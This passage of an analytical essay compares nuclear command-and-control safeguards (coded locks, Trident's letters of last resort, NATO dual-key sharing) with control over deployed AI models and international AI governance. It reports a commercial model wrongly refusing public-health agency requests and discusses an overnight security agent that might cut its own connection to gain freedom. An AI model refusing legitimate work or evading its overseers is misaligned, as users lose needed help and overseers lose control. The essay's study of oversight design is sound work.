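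Now suppose a government trusts its officers much less and puts the chance of unauthorized use ten times higher, at 1 in 500 without the code and 1 in 5,000 with it. The code then prevents a loss of 0.18 points a year. Even if the code always arrived too late, it would add a loss of only 0.1 points a year. A government this suspicious should keep its codes at headquarters however short the warning and look for some other way to survive a strike on its leaders, roughly as the Soviet Union did.

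*B* is the hardest number to choose. When a valid order to retaliate fails, deterrence has already failed, and firing back may save few lives. Much of the harm comes earlier, because an enemy who thinks a check will block retaliation has more reason to attack. The check would then raise both the chance of war and the chance of failing to respond, but the formula treats the chance of war as fixed.

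### Locks on submarines

Submarines do not fit the table well, because a hidden boat can wait for hours or days. The danger is instead that the code will never arrive, though if it travels in the same message as the order, a crew that misses the message has no order to carry out anyway. A 12-digit code adds only about 40 bits to the message, which the Navy's very low frequency broadcast can send in less than a second.

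A lock of this kind therefore does little harm to the "always" side unless the crew has permission to fire without a message. When commanders had such permission, a code kept on shore could have made it useless. Once presidents withdrew it, leaving submarines unlocked brought much more risk than benefit. The lock was completed in 1997, five years after the last known delegation ended, which fits this reasoning, though the two decisions may have had separate causes. Britain still lets its submarine crews launch without an outside code and gives them sealed instructions in case the government is destroyed.

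### Where the model runs

A developer that runs a model on its own servers has something like central unlock control over it. Someone who has openly released weights is more like an American submarine crew before 1997, which could launch without an unlock code from outside. A copy on an isolated government network gives the government the same independence from the developer without giving it to the public.

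Claude, Anthropic's model, was the first of its kind on the US military's classified networks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how little control Anthropic had there. Anthropic supplied the model, and the department and its cloud providers tested it before use. After that, Anthropic could not access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users asked. A monitor recorded a risk score for each request, but it could not intervene, and Anthropic could not read the scores. The company's usage policy banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the policy was enforced only through the contract.

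This arrangement protects the user from a supplier who changes their mind or a network connection that fails. It also prevents the supplier from fixing anything remotely. The copies do not change after delivery, so correcting a fault in the weights means training a new model and replacing the old one.

Central control can also fail by blocking a valid order. The AI equivalent is a model refusing a legitimate request. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency that studies dangerous diseases. Anthropic then worked with the agency and outside partners to fix this.

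Valid requests to an AI model are also far more frequent than valid launch orders. If a supplier's filter wrongly blocks 1 request in 1,000, a headquarters that sends 10,000 a day will have about ten valid requests blocked each day. This is a nuisance if the requests are to summarize reports, and the filter may still be worth having. But when the request is to shoot down a missile heading for a ship, even a short delay could be fatal, so the user would want a local copy of the model and clear rules set beforehand.

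### The dispute over a supplier's veto

In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing surveillance law had not anticipated AI. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to designate it a supply chain risk.

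The Pentagon's case was largely about ensuring that its orders would be carried out. *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (Axios, 2026) reports that officials called it unworkable to argue over individual uses with a supplier. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, wrote in a memo that Anthropic might try to disable or alter its model during military operations. He also said Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the bans.

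The two complaints involve different kinds of control. A remote switch would have given Anthropic physical control, like a headquarters that keeps the unlock code. A required phone call would have made Anthropic a release authority for certain uses, but only a contract would have stopped the military from going ahead without calling. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the switch did not exist, and the government backed away from its argument about the switch. On August 27, the court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

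The complaint about authority is stronger. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argued that a company cannot embed itself in military systems while keeping a "private veto" over lawful operations (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). Feaver and Geers add civilian control to the always/never problem as a third demand, and a supplier's veto shows why this demand is separate from the other two. A company's lock might prevent misuse even though voters did not choose the company. But refusing to sell a product for a use the maker thinks unsafe is an ordinary commercial choice, and the court noted that Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

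Anthropic lost a parallel case under a different law. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington held, with one judge dissenting, that the defense secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of new technology. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company asked the full court in October to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

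### What the newer contracts settle

OpenAI chose an arrangement closer to central control. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in which the company runs and can update its own safety filters. OpenAI staff with security clearances help oversee the work. The contract allows use for all lawful purposes, with limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and OpenAI could terminate it if the government broke the terms.

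OpenAI argues that its cloud-only rule makes fully autonomous weapons impossible, because they would need a model running on the device. This is true of a drone that has to work without a connection, but one with a reliable link could still take instructions from a model in a data center. The filters and the contract would have to prevent that use.

The published terms let OpenAI block individual requests, but they do not settle whether it could lawfully cut off service during an operation. The Pentagon also seems to have wanted fewer blocked requests. The Intercept (2026) obtained a document in which the Defense Department asked for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that this was an early draft, and that it had rejected the language and kept it out of the signed contract. The Intercept, however, had requested only final, signed documents.

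Google reportedly accepted less control. Its April 2026 agreement with the Pentagon states that the military should not use its model for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*, which cites The Information, the agreement gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings, the counterpart of the lock on a nuclear weapon, at the government's request.

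A contract for "all lawful uses" resembles predelegation because the supplier approves a class of actions in advance instead of judging each one. It shares the weakness that Feaver and Geers found in nuclear predelegation. If only the user can see how a model is being used, the user also decides whether each use falls within the permission.

The Pentagon has reduced its dependence on any one supplier. Michael said in September that about 90% of classified work had moved off Claude (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He called relying on a single model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, replacing a model on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining its users takes much longer. In October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon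 Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the department had found an adequate replacement.

Having several suppliers strengthens the "always" side, just as having several launch crews does, because one refusal no longer stops the mission. It weakens the "never" side if the department can take a refused request to another company. With four interchangeable models, a use is blocked only if all four suppliers block it, so the department is limited only by the most permissive contract.

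## British Trident: no electronic locks, and the letters of last resort

British submarine crews have never needed an unlock code from shore to launch their missiles, but they must have a valid order from the prime minister. One of Britain's four missile submarines is always on patrol, carrying everything it needs to fire its American-built Trident missiles. A captain could therefore act on a letter from a prime minister who had already died.

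### From the prime minister to the trigger

*United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019) describes how a launch order reaches a submarine. John Gower is a retired rear admiral who commanded two submarines and later ran policy on nuclear command at the Ministry of Defence. Only the prime minister can order a launch, but in a crisis he or she may appoint deputies who would make the decision if the prime minister died.

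The prime minister would probably give the order from a bunker under the ministry's main building in London. Staff draft a message that identifies the chosen targets, the launch time and any special constraints. The prime minister authenticates it, staff encode it, and from then on two operators handle it together at every stage. It goes to the military headquarters at Northwood, outside London, and from there to the submarine, according to Marshall, in *Does Britain Really Have A 'Big, Red Nuclear Button'?*

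On board, two officers authenticate and decode the message, using two separate sets of codes that match the ones used in the prime minister's presence. Neither officer is the captain, so a captain cannot invent an order without their help. The second-in-command then carries the printed message to the control room, holding it in the air while another officer watches from behind to make sure nobody switches it. Acton (2008), in *Trident on the Radio*, calls this a "classic piece of excruciating Britishness", but it reduces the risk that the crew will authenticate one message and act on another, much as the signers at Bybit looked at one transaction and approved a different one.

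The boat also has a launch key. The Japan Times (2025) reported that during a drill that March, the captain of HMS Vanguard's crew showed Prime Minister Keir Starmer where they keep it. The weapons engineer officer fires the missiles with a trigger shaped like the handle of a Colt revolver.

Nobody can redirect or destroy a Trident missile after launch. London also could not be sure that a cancellation had reached a submarine in time, because submarines on patrol avoid transmitting signals that could reveal their position. Gower writes that officials would advise a doubtful prime minister to wait until the last safe moment rather than send an order early and hope to cancel it. Drills use separate encryption and dummy data, which should prevent a mix-up like the one that caused the American alert of 1971.

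### The bicycle lock

In 1995 a member of the House of Lords asked whether British Trident missiles would have coded locks like the American ones. The government would not comment in detail (Hansard, 1995).

The BBC program *Newsnight* reported in 2007 that until the Royal Air Force retired its last nuclear bombs in 1998, crews armed them by turning a bicycle lock key, and the bombs had no other security of their own. It also reported that Trident had no PAL. Both findings are taken from a summary by WSWS (2007), a socialist news site with little sympathy for the ministry. UK Defence Journal confirms that a submarine commander can launch with the crew's support and without anyone transmitting a code.

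*Newsnight* also found papers from 1966, when Solly Zuckerman, the government's chief scientific adviser on defense, wanted "ironclad" control over the weapons. The Royal Navy replied that it would be "invidious" to suggest that its officers might defy clear orders, and the plan went no further.

In 2007 the ministry gave a more practical reason. It said key members of a crew of 150 must work together to launch, and would first have to be satisfied that the prime minister had ordered it. With so many people involved, it said, PALs were "not relevant". *Newsnight* reported that crews also learn to spot a rogue commander and deal with him.

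This is a fair answer to the fear of one mad captain. It is less convincing if several senior officers act together, because most of the 150 probably never see the message and have to take their superiors' word for it. The officer who would pull the trigger on HMS Vigilant said in an interview quoted in HuffPost UK's *Trident Nuclear Weapons* that at sea "you don't know the whole story" and have to trust the people giving the orders. The United States decided to add locks even though its submarines also need several people to launch.

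Gower has a better argument. Britain is small, and a heavy attack could destroy both its leaders and its means of sending an order or an unlock code. Keeping the code in the captain's safe would solve that problem, but the lock would then add little security, as with the Minuteman launch centers before 1977. Engineers could perhaps build a lock that opened by itself after several days without a signal from shore, but a rogue crew could disconnect the antenna and wait.

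Britain therefore has to choose between a lock whose code is held outside the submarine and the ability to fire as a last resort if no code can be sent. That last resort is the only strong reason to do without the lock. The missiles are normally at several days' notice to fire, so taking a few more seconds to send a code would make no difference.

It does not excuse the bicycle locks on the air force's bombs. A bomb at an air base was far easier to seize than a submarine in the deep ocean. Aircraft can't wait long for orders, so the air force's commander had been given authority in advance to retaliate if nuclear weapons had exploded in Britain and he could not reach the political leadership. A coded lock would still have allowed this if his headquarters held the code.

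How much the last resort is worth depends on how likely Britain is to need it. *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2024), a broadly admiring post on the defense blog Thin Pinstriped Line, argues that it would be practically impossible for a surprise attack to wipe out every possible decision-maker. A critic could reply that Britain has given up a useful lock for a practically impossible case. The post answers that the arrangement deters an enemy from trying. That is plausible, but nobody can measure how much deterrence the last resort adds to the several backups that come before it.

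### What the prime minister writes

Britain's top civil servant tells each new prime minister to write the letters, according to ABC News' *British PM’s 1st day at 10 Downing St*. After a briefing on the options, the prime minister handwrites the same instructions to the captains of all four submarines. Each letter goes into a safe inside another safe, according to Forces News' *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse*. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy that prime minister's letters unread, reportedly by burning them.

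Officials have confirmed little more. In July 2026, as Andy Burnham took over from Starmer, the Ministry of Defence answered a Freedom of Information request. According to tompashby's *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains*, the ministry said it held no information on the options and suggested asking the Cabinet Office, which administers the letters. The ministry also repeated that it does not keep superseded letters.

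The best-known list of options comes from an unnamed "veteran nuclear planner" who spoke to the historian Peter Hennessy. Arms Control Wonk's *MAD nukes and Englishmen* (2007) reproduces it:

- put the submarine under American command, if the United States is still there
- go to Australia, if it is still there
- destroy Moscow, or the capital of whichever country attacked
- use your own judgment.

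Marshall and Forces News both include an order not to retaliate, which is missing from the planner's list. The options may not be fixed, since a prime minister writing on a blank sheet could choose something else.

A few politicians have discussed their choice. James Callaghan, prime minister in the late 1970s, said he would have used the weapons if he had felt it necessary. Denis Healey, a former defense secretary, said he would not have retaliated if the decision had come to him. Forces News also reports that John Major, Tony Blair and Gordon Brown gave instructions never to use nuclear weapons against civilian targets, citing a BBC interview without giving its date. Such a disclosure would be remarkable, so the claim needs better evidence.

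Gower argues that the letters deter an attack whatever they contain, because an enemy can't rule out an order to retaliate. A prime minister can therefore order restraint without weakening the deterrent, as long as the order stays secret.

### How a captain would decide that Britain was gone

The letter would be used only if several backups had failed. A government brief from the 1980s, which Thin Pinstriped Line quotes, provided for one nuclear deputy in Whitehall and another at Northwood. If ministers had dispersed to the countryside in time, the most senior surviving minister could also take control.

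The brief then sets out what a captain should do if all of these failed. If there were signs of a nuclear attack on Britain, or if all naval broadcasts had been silent for four hours, he was to open an envelope from the commander of the fleet. It contained the conditions for opening the prime minister's envelope. These instructions were for Polaris, the missile system before Trident. Accounts of the current procedure don't mention a first envelope.

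Gower says only that the current process is long and has many stages. Marshall says it takes several days. Hennessy wrote that one of the last tests is whether *Today*, the morning news program on BBC Radio 4, has been off the air for days. No official source has confirmed this well-known detail. Submarines reportedly went on nuclear alert briefly in 2004, when a power cut took Radio 4 off the air for 15 minutes, which is hard to reconcile with a test that takes days.

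The delay makes sense because silence alone is weak evidence of destruction. Suppose that on a given patrol there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that an attack destroys the British state, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that an ordinary fault silences the naval broadcasts for four hours. Silence would then mean destruction only about 1 time in 100. Suppose also that each further test, such as listening for Radio 4, gives a false alarm 1 time in 100. One alarm would raise the probability of destruction to about a half, and a second would raise it to 99%.

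These figures are invented, and they assume the tests fail independently, but a broken antenna would cut off every signal at once. A captain could rule that out by tuning in to a French or American station, and might learn from its news what had happened to Britain.

### A genuine order with nobody to explain it

The letter is about as well authenticated as an order can be. The prime minister wrote it by hand, officials delivered it, and it stayed sealed in a safe. A forger has no radio message to imitate. Any doubts the captain had would be about whether the conditions had been met and what the prime minister meant.

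If the letter contains only the word "retaliate", the captain has to work out who attacked from whatever he has managed to hear, and then choose targets. Gower infers that the boat sails with the information to strike a wide range of adversaries, so the equipment would not narrow the choice. The prime minister may also have written the letter years earlier, with a different enemy in mind. Because the letter is secret, no lawyer or naval officer can read it beforehand and point out ambiguous sentences.

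The option to let the captain use his own judgment is odder still. The Ferret's *Trident commanders ‘not legally responsible’ for nuclear attack* describes a dispute between Gower and Robert Forsyth, another former submarine commander. Gower argued that a captain on patrol cannot know enough to judge whether a strike is necessary or legal, so the responsibility rests with the prime minister. Forsyth thought this put captains in an "impossible position", since they could still be party to a war crime. If Gower is right about what captains can know, this option leaves the decision to someone who is not equipped to make it. Arms Control Wonk also reports hearsay from senior naval figures that a captain might use his own judgment even if the letter told him to retaliate.

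Accounts differ on when the old letter expires after a change of prime minister. According to the 1980s brief for an incoming government, Margaret Thatcher's instructions "cease to be operative". But a submarine at sea can't collect a new handwritten letter, and by other accounts the old one stays in force until the replacement arrives. Immediate expiry would leave the submarine on patrol without last-resort orders, while a delay would mean the captain might carry out the wishes of a prime minister whom voters had just removed.

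### An AI agent that cannot reach anyone

The British accounts do not discuss AI, so any lesson for AI agents is an analogy. Suppose an agent guarding a hospital's network overnight detects an intruder and can't reach the administrator who approves its actions. The administrator could have left standing instructions telling the agent to act, hold back, take orders from someone else, or use its own judgment. These are much the same choices a prime minister has.

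Fixing authority in advance is a good idea for AI agents too, because the administrator can decide calmly what the agent may do, and the agent doesn't have to guess when the administrator doesn't respond. The instructions should also expire, perhaps at eight the next morning or as soon as the administrator changes jobs. Unlike a submarine, the agent is normally on a network, so new instructions can replace old ones without a gap. Software outside the agent should enforce the expiry, since otherwise the expiry depends on the agent's clock and compliance.

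The Polaris envelopes suggest another safeguard, having one person write the instructions and another define the emergency. A separate program could hold the credentials for drastic actions and release them only after checking the conditions itself. Britain has no equivalent lock because it trusts the captain to check them.

The captain's judgment is much harder to replace. He has spent years in submarines, knows what an ordinary radio fault looks like, and has other officers who can argue with him. The agent would also have poorer evidence. Suppose the administrator misses a night-time message 1 time in 5, while an attack that cuts off the administrator happens on 1 night in 10,000. Only about 1 in 2,000 unanswered messages would then be due to such an attack.

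Silence is also easier to fake in the hospital. An intruder there might only have to block one messaging service, whereas an enemy trying to trick a British captain might have to keep the navy's broadcasts and the BBC off the air for days. An agent could even cut the connection itself to gain more freedom.

Unlike a submarine, an agent can usually call for help without putting itself in danger. Its instructions should therefore name deputies and require it to try to reach them before doing anything drastic. If nobody answers, it could be allowed to take steps that someone can reverse later, such as disconnecting an infected computer that no patient depends on. It should not be allowed to wipe the hospital's records. With these limits, some intruders will do damage that a bolder agent would have prevented. But a thousand copies of an agent with the same instructions could all misread the same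 network outage, whereas a mistaken captain commands only one submarine.

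## NATO nuclear sharing and joint control by states

A British captain can fire Trident without a code from any other country. From 1959 to 1963, the Royal Air Force operated 60 American Thor missiles in Britain, but launching one of those required a British officer and an American officer, each with a key.

### Two keys for one missile

The British key started the launch and the American key armed the warhead (Twigge and Scott, 2000, *The Other Other Missiles of October*). Each officer took orders from a separate national chain of command. Each government therefore had a physical veto, because it could stop the weapon from working by withholding its key.

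Planners first meant to keep the warheads in American stores until a crisis. Readying the missiles with warheads from the store at Lakenheath would have taken 57 hours, and British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy attack. In May 1960 officials decided to leave the warheads on the missiles, which cut the time to 15 minutes. This made it hard to argue that the United States still had exclusive custody of the warheads. Secretary of State Christian Herter heard the objection that the British could also claim exclusive custody if holding one of two keys was enough to establish it.

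The dual-key system was also easier to bypass than it appeared. In 1960 a British launch officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway, and engineers had to correct the fault in every missile. Another officer recalled that finding ways past the system was "a game we all played". Thor never had a PAL, so Twigge and Scott think British crews might have managed to arm their missiles alone. They find it almost inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British, because only one American took part in each launch. Though the two vetoes were formally equal, the British one was stronger in practice because the British had more people at the site.

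The United States also put Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey. Henry Owen, a State Department planner, warned in a memo published by the National Security Archive that the missiles would give Turkey a lasting power to start a general war by mistake. A two-key system was meant to prevent this, but President Kennedy did not rely on it during the Cuban missile crisis. According to the History News Network, he ordered that the Jupiters in both countries be destroyed or disabled if anyone tried to fire them without his permission, and the order applied even after a nuclear attack.

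### From a request to an armed aircraft

The United States keeps about 100 B61 bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, according to *A Nuclear Veto?* (Majnemer, 2025). The bombs are stored in vaults in the floors of aircraft shelters, under the planes that would carry them. The United States has custody of the bombs, which have permissive action links (PALs), and some host countries supply aircraft and pilots. Outsiders cannot check whether a vault holds a real bomb or a training dummy, and *NATO Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) notes a dispute over whether any bombs remain in Turkey.

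The exact procedure for using them is secret. Majnemer's account, together with a history of the Cold War arrangements by Michaels (2022), *No Annihilation Without Representation*, suggests roughly these steps:

1. A front-line commander asks to use nuclear weapons, and a senior NATO commander takes the request to the allied governments.
2. NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, which includes every ally except France, approves the mission.
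3. The US president authorizes it. A 2022 NATO factsheet says the British prime minister must do so too.
4. American custodians unlock the bomb and release it to the host country's aircraft.
5. The host government lets its pilot take off. Other allies may help with refueling, reconnaissance or attacks on air defenses.

The United States can stop a nuclear sharing mission by withholding the bomb or the code that unlocks it, and a host country such as the Netherlands can stop it by keeping its aircraft on the ground. Neither government can force the other to take part, and the host cannot unlock the bomb itself.

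However, the United States could get around a host's refusal by flying the bombs out or bringing in its own aircraft to carry them. In Italy, the bombs at Ghedi are for Italian aircraft, while those at Aviano are for American aircraft. A host could close its airspace or obstruct the base, though Majnemer doubts that every host would be willing or able to do this. A host can therefore firmly refuse the use of its own aircraft, but it has much less power to veto the use of the bombs.

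Allies without bombs on their soil have even weaker means of blocking a strike. They could refuse to send tankers or escorts, but the United States could use its own. Their main protection is the rule that the Nuclear Planning Group must agree, and a real consensus would be hard to get. If each of its 31 members independently had a 95% chance of approving a justified strike, all 31 would approve only about 20% of the time, compared with 90% for two governments. Allies would influence one another, which should improve the odds, but an enemy could still hope that one of them would refuse. Majnemer calls this a trade-off between credibility and consensus, which is the always/never problem applied to governments instead of launch crews.

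### A veto and a promise to consult

In June 1958 the American diplomat Robert Murphy and the British diplomat Sir Patrick Dean signed an agreement on how their countries would decide to launch a nuclear attack from Britain. Their *Report to the President and the Prime Minister* (1958) says the two leaders would reach a "joint decision" by speaking to each other personally. The agreement covered the Thor missiles, British bombers carrying American weapons, and American strategic bombers based in Britain.

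A British key backed up the promise for the Thor missiles, but for the American bombers Britain had only the telephone call between the leaders. The agreement let the United States move its aircraft out of Britain and did not cover American forces elsewhere. If radar showed an attack coming, the American commander could send his alert bombers toward their targets before the leaders had spoken, provided the bombers waited at a set line for further orders.

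Jones (2024), in *A matter of joint decision*, found that pressure from Parliament helped bring about the agreement, and that later presidents and prime ministers renewed it. In 1983, when American cruise missiles were coming to Britain, ministers considered asking for a second key. Michaels reports that they decided against it because asking would imply that they had lost confidence in the Americans. Allies who want a physical veto often face this difficulty, because asking for one makes them seem to distrust their partner's promise.

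Most allies got less than a joint decision. At Athens in May 1962, NATO ministers agreed on guidelines for consulting about nuclear use. If the Soviet Union attacked with nuclear weapons, the chances to consult would be "extremely limited". If it launched a large conventional attack, the allies expected to consult. The guidelines made prior consultation a condition of nuclear use only for smaller or more ambiguous attacks. That year the United States also promised to consult its allies about nuclear use anywhere in the world, but only if time permitted. Days after the Athens meeting, a member of Parliament asked whether consulting "as far as it is possible" was the same as a joint decision. In the reply recorded in Hansard (1962), the defense minister distinguished the two and applied "joint decision" only to the agreement between Britain and the United States.

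| Arrangement | What the United States promised | How the ally could physically refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Thor missiles in Britain | Joint decision | Withhold the launch key |
| American bombers in Britain | Joint decision by the two leaders | Obstruct the base |
| Jupiter missiles in Italy | Agreement of both governments | Withhold a key |
| Other American weapons in Italy, from 1962 | Agreement of both governments | Ground its own forces or obstruct the base |
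| Athens guidelines, for all allies | Consultation in some cases | Usually no means |

Canada's agreement had a written exception to joint control. Lester Pearson, then leader of the opposition, told Canadians in 1963 that an American finger would be on the trigger but a Canadian one would be on the safety catch. Procedures adopted two years later let the commander of North American air defense skip Canadian approval in emergencies, including a Soviet attack on North America or another ally. This was reasonable for air defense, but it removed Canada's veto in the situation where the weapons were most likely to be used.

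Allies did not always want more say in decisions to use nuclear weapons. West German officials feared that a long debate would delay nuclear use until the fighting had reached the German interior, and that giving too many allies the power to block nuclear use would weaken deterrence. In the 1950s, some Danish officials worried that if voters knew Denmark could influence the decision, they would press the government to refuse.

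### Greece and Turkey, 1974

In July 1974 Greece's military rulers staged a coup in Cyprus, and Turkey invaded the island. Greece and Turkey both hosted American nuclear weapons and were now close to war. According to the National Security Archive, Secretary of State Kissinger assured the British foreign secretary that the weapons in both countries "had been secured", but he did not explain how. Defense Secretary Schlesinger learned at the time that many tactical weapons still had no PALs, so keeping them safe depended heavily on guards and fences.

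The OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's official history, blames some of the trouble on Schlesinger and his predecessors, who valued the two countries' positions so highly that they disregarded concerns about their governments' behavior.

The danger returned the next year, after Congress cut off military aid to Turkey and Turkey closed American installations in response. In August 1975 General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told President Ford that "a couple of Turks wandered into these areas", apparently meaning the storage sites. If the American officer in charge lost contact with the outside, he was free to start shooting. Brown wanted to allow this only in an obvious raid. Schlesinger suggested telling the Turkish government that there had been some mistake and then removing the weapons.

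The Turks made no move against the weapons, and Brown thought they had behaved very responsibly. American custody held without being seriously challenged. A small detachment surrounded by the host's army can keep a bomb from a few intruders, but it can keep the bomb from the host government only if that government is unwilling to fight for it.

### Whether sharing breaks the Non-Proliferation Treaty

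The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids nuclear-armed members from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and forbids the other members from receiving either. The United States argues that NATO's arrangement complies because the bombs stay under American control in peacetime. It would transfer them to an ally only after a decision to go to war, when, it argues, the treaty would no longer apply.

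Many non-aligned countries reject the American reading of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They argue that the text has no exception for war, and that training a Belgian or German pilot to drop a nuclear bomb is preparation for a forbidden transfer. The American case is strong for peacetime, since a host without the code does not control a bomb in any useful sense, but weaker for wartime, because control passes to the host once its pilot takes off with an unlocked bomb. The United States explained its reading to Soviet negotiators before the treaty was signed, which helps show what those two governments thought they had agreed to but does less to bind countries that joined later and disagree.

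Russia long criticized NATO's arrangement, then adopted a similar one. *Nuclear weapons sharing 2023* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2023) reports that by late 2023 Russia said it was sending nuclear-capable launchers to Belarus and training Belarusian troops to use them, and claimed to have placed nuclear weapons there. President Putin defended this by saying Russia would keep control of the weapons, just as the United States did in Europe.

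### Deployments in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Britain announced that it would buy 12 F-35A fighters and join NATO's nuclear mission. The aircraft would carry American B61 nuclear bombs, so Britain would again have weapons that it could use only with American authorization. In July, analysts who tracked a military transport flight to Lakenheath suspected that American bombs had already returned to Britain.

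More allies may join NATO's nuclear sharing mission. A Financial Times article, discussed by the blogger walberque, described Washington as open to deployments beyond the six countries hosting nuclear-capable aircraft. The article also said that the talks might not change the sharing arrangements, and walberque criticizes it for taking back its own startling claim. Hosting nuclear-capable aircraft is a much smaller step than hosting nuclear bombs. A NATO official quoted by UK Defence Journal said that the United States was "fully leaning in" to the sharing mission.

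Majnemer is more worried about trust. President Trump has threatened the sovereignty of Canada and Greenland and made the defense of allies sound conditional on their military spending. An ally that has only a promise of consultation has to consider whether he would keep it.

Russia announced in December 2025 that its Oreshnik missile, which can carry nuclear warheads, had entered service in Belarus. No public evidence shows that Belarus has a key, a code or any other physical means of blocking a launch.

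### Proposals for shared control of AI

Several proposals would give more than one government a say over the largest AI training runs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) starts with national rules under which regulators might eventually have to approve each run in advance. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would then restrict advanced chips to countries whose rules an international agency had certified.

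This is a weaker control than a PAL because an exporter can refuse only future shipments. Belfield's plan does include security features on the chips, but they come only after a registry and audits.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter system, led by the United States and China. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The ban would have stopped DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose training used about four times the limit. The two governments would sit on an executive council, which could admit others later, and each could use its own intelligence services to check compliance. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist.

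If both governments had to approve each run in the middle band, each would have a veto much like those in the Thor missile arrangement. These vetoes would do less harm than nuclear ones, because NATO loses credibility if its members look too divided to retaliate, whereas a month's wait for approval usually only delays a training run. The exception is a race against someone outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next country would need perhaps two years.

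Belfield's most ambitious proposal is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train the most advanced models together. He argues that it could be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project run by one company or one country. The partners would need a voting rule. In 1963 the strategist Klaus Knorr proposed one for NATO, under which five allies would decide on nuclear use in wartime by majority vote. Three countries without nuclear weapons could then have outvoted the two that owned them, which Michaels considers hardly credible. An AI project that relied on American chips and engineers would have the same problem if its other members could outvote Washington. If only Washington had a veto, the other members would be closer to Canada's position than to Britain's with Thor.

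### What would stay in the vault

NATO nuclear sharing works because a host country cannot copy the bombs stored on its territory. If each partner in an AI project received a usable copy of the weights, each would have the equivalent of both the bomb and the code to unlock it, and a rule requiring joint approval would depend only on the partners' promise to follow it.

The partners could instead keep the weights encrypted and divide the key among themselves. But the country hosting the chips would be best placed to steal the weights while the model ran. American custodians had much the same problem in Turkey.

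Chips are a better counterpart to the bomb because nobody can copy them. If a data center in the Netherlands used chips that needed a monthly license from Washington, the Dutch government could stop a model from being trained there by cutting the power, and the American government could stop it by letting the license lapse. But the United States could still train the same model in Texas, much as it could fly a B61 out of a Dutch base on its own aircraft. To give the Dutch a real veto, the agreement would have to cover the Texas data center too.

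Thor had this limitation too, because its two keys controlled only 60 missiles. Britain could still use its own nuclear bombers, and the United States could still use its thousands of other weapons. A shared veto over one AI project would likewise leave each partner free to build its own model, unless the agreement also limited the partners' work outside the project.

Chips can serve this purpose only as long as a dangerous model needs many of them. Belfield estimated that the largest training run in 2030 could take tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of electricity, which would be very hard to hide. He acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms reduced that need, or if developers learned to spread training across many sites. Running a finished model already takes far fewer chips, so a veto over training is easier to enforce than one over use.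 A joint project would also teach its members much of what it takes to train another model, whereas Dutch pilots who train to drop B61 bombs do not learn how to make them.

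## Storing warheads apart from their delivery systems

Storing the Thor missiles' warheads separately, as originally planned, would have been a stronger safeguard than the two launch keys, because a missile cannot deliver a warhead that is still in another building, even if its crew has every key and code.

Separation is a physical form of authorization, because a weapon can't be used until the people who hold each part hand it over, drivers move it, and technicians fit the pieces together. A rogue officer would need many helpers and a lot of time, and other people, including foreign governments with satellites, might notice the trucks. In a war, the delay and visibility become drawbacks.

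### American cores in civilian hands

Early American atomic bombs had a removable core, the piece of plutonium or uranium that produces the nuclear explosion. It could be stored separately from the casing, which held the conventional explosives and electronics. The Atomic Energy Commission at first held both parts, which is how President Truman controlled nuclear use before the written policy of 1948, as Wellerstein notes.

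Separate storage reduced readiness. The US Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) recounts that in April 1947 Truman was shocked to learn that the country had about 13 bombs, none of them assembled, and no competent team to assemble them. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, estimates that an attack on the Soviet Union would have taken weeks at least. But according to Knight-Boyle, Strategic Air Command was then planning on 40 to 45 days to go to war, so keeping the bombs elsewhere did not add much delay. By 1957 it needed two hours, and separate storage would have delayed it considerably.

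Civilian custody was also limited in practice. At one storage site, called Baker, the commission had 11 people and the military had about 500, including two assembly teams of 77 men each and some 200 guards. At least one member of the commission thought its custody had become "an empty concept".

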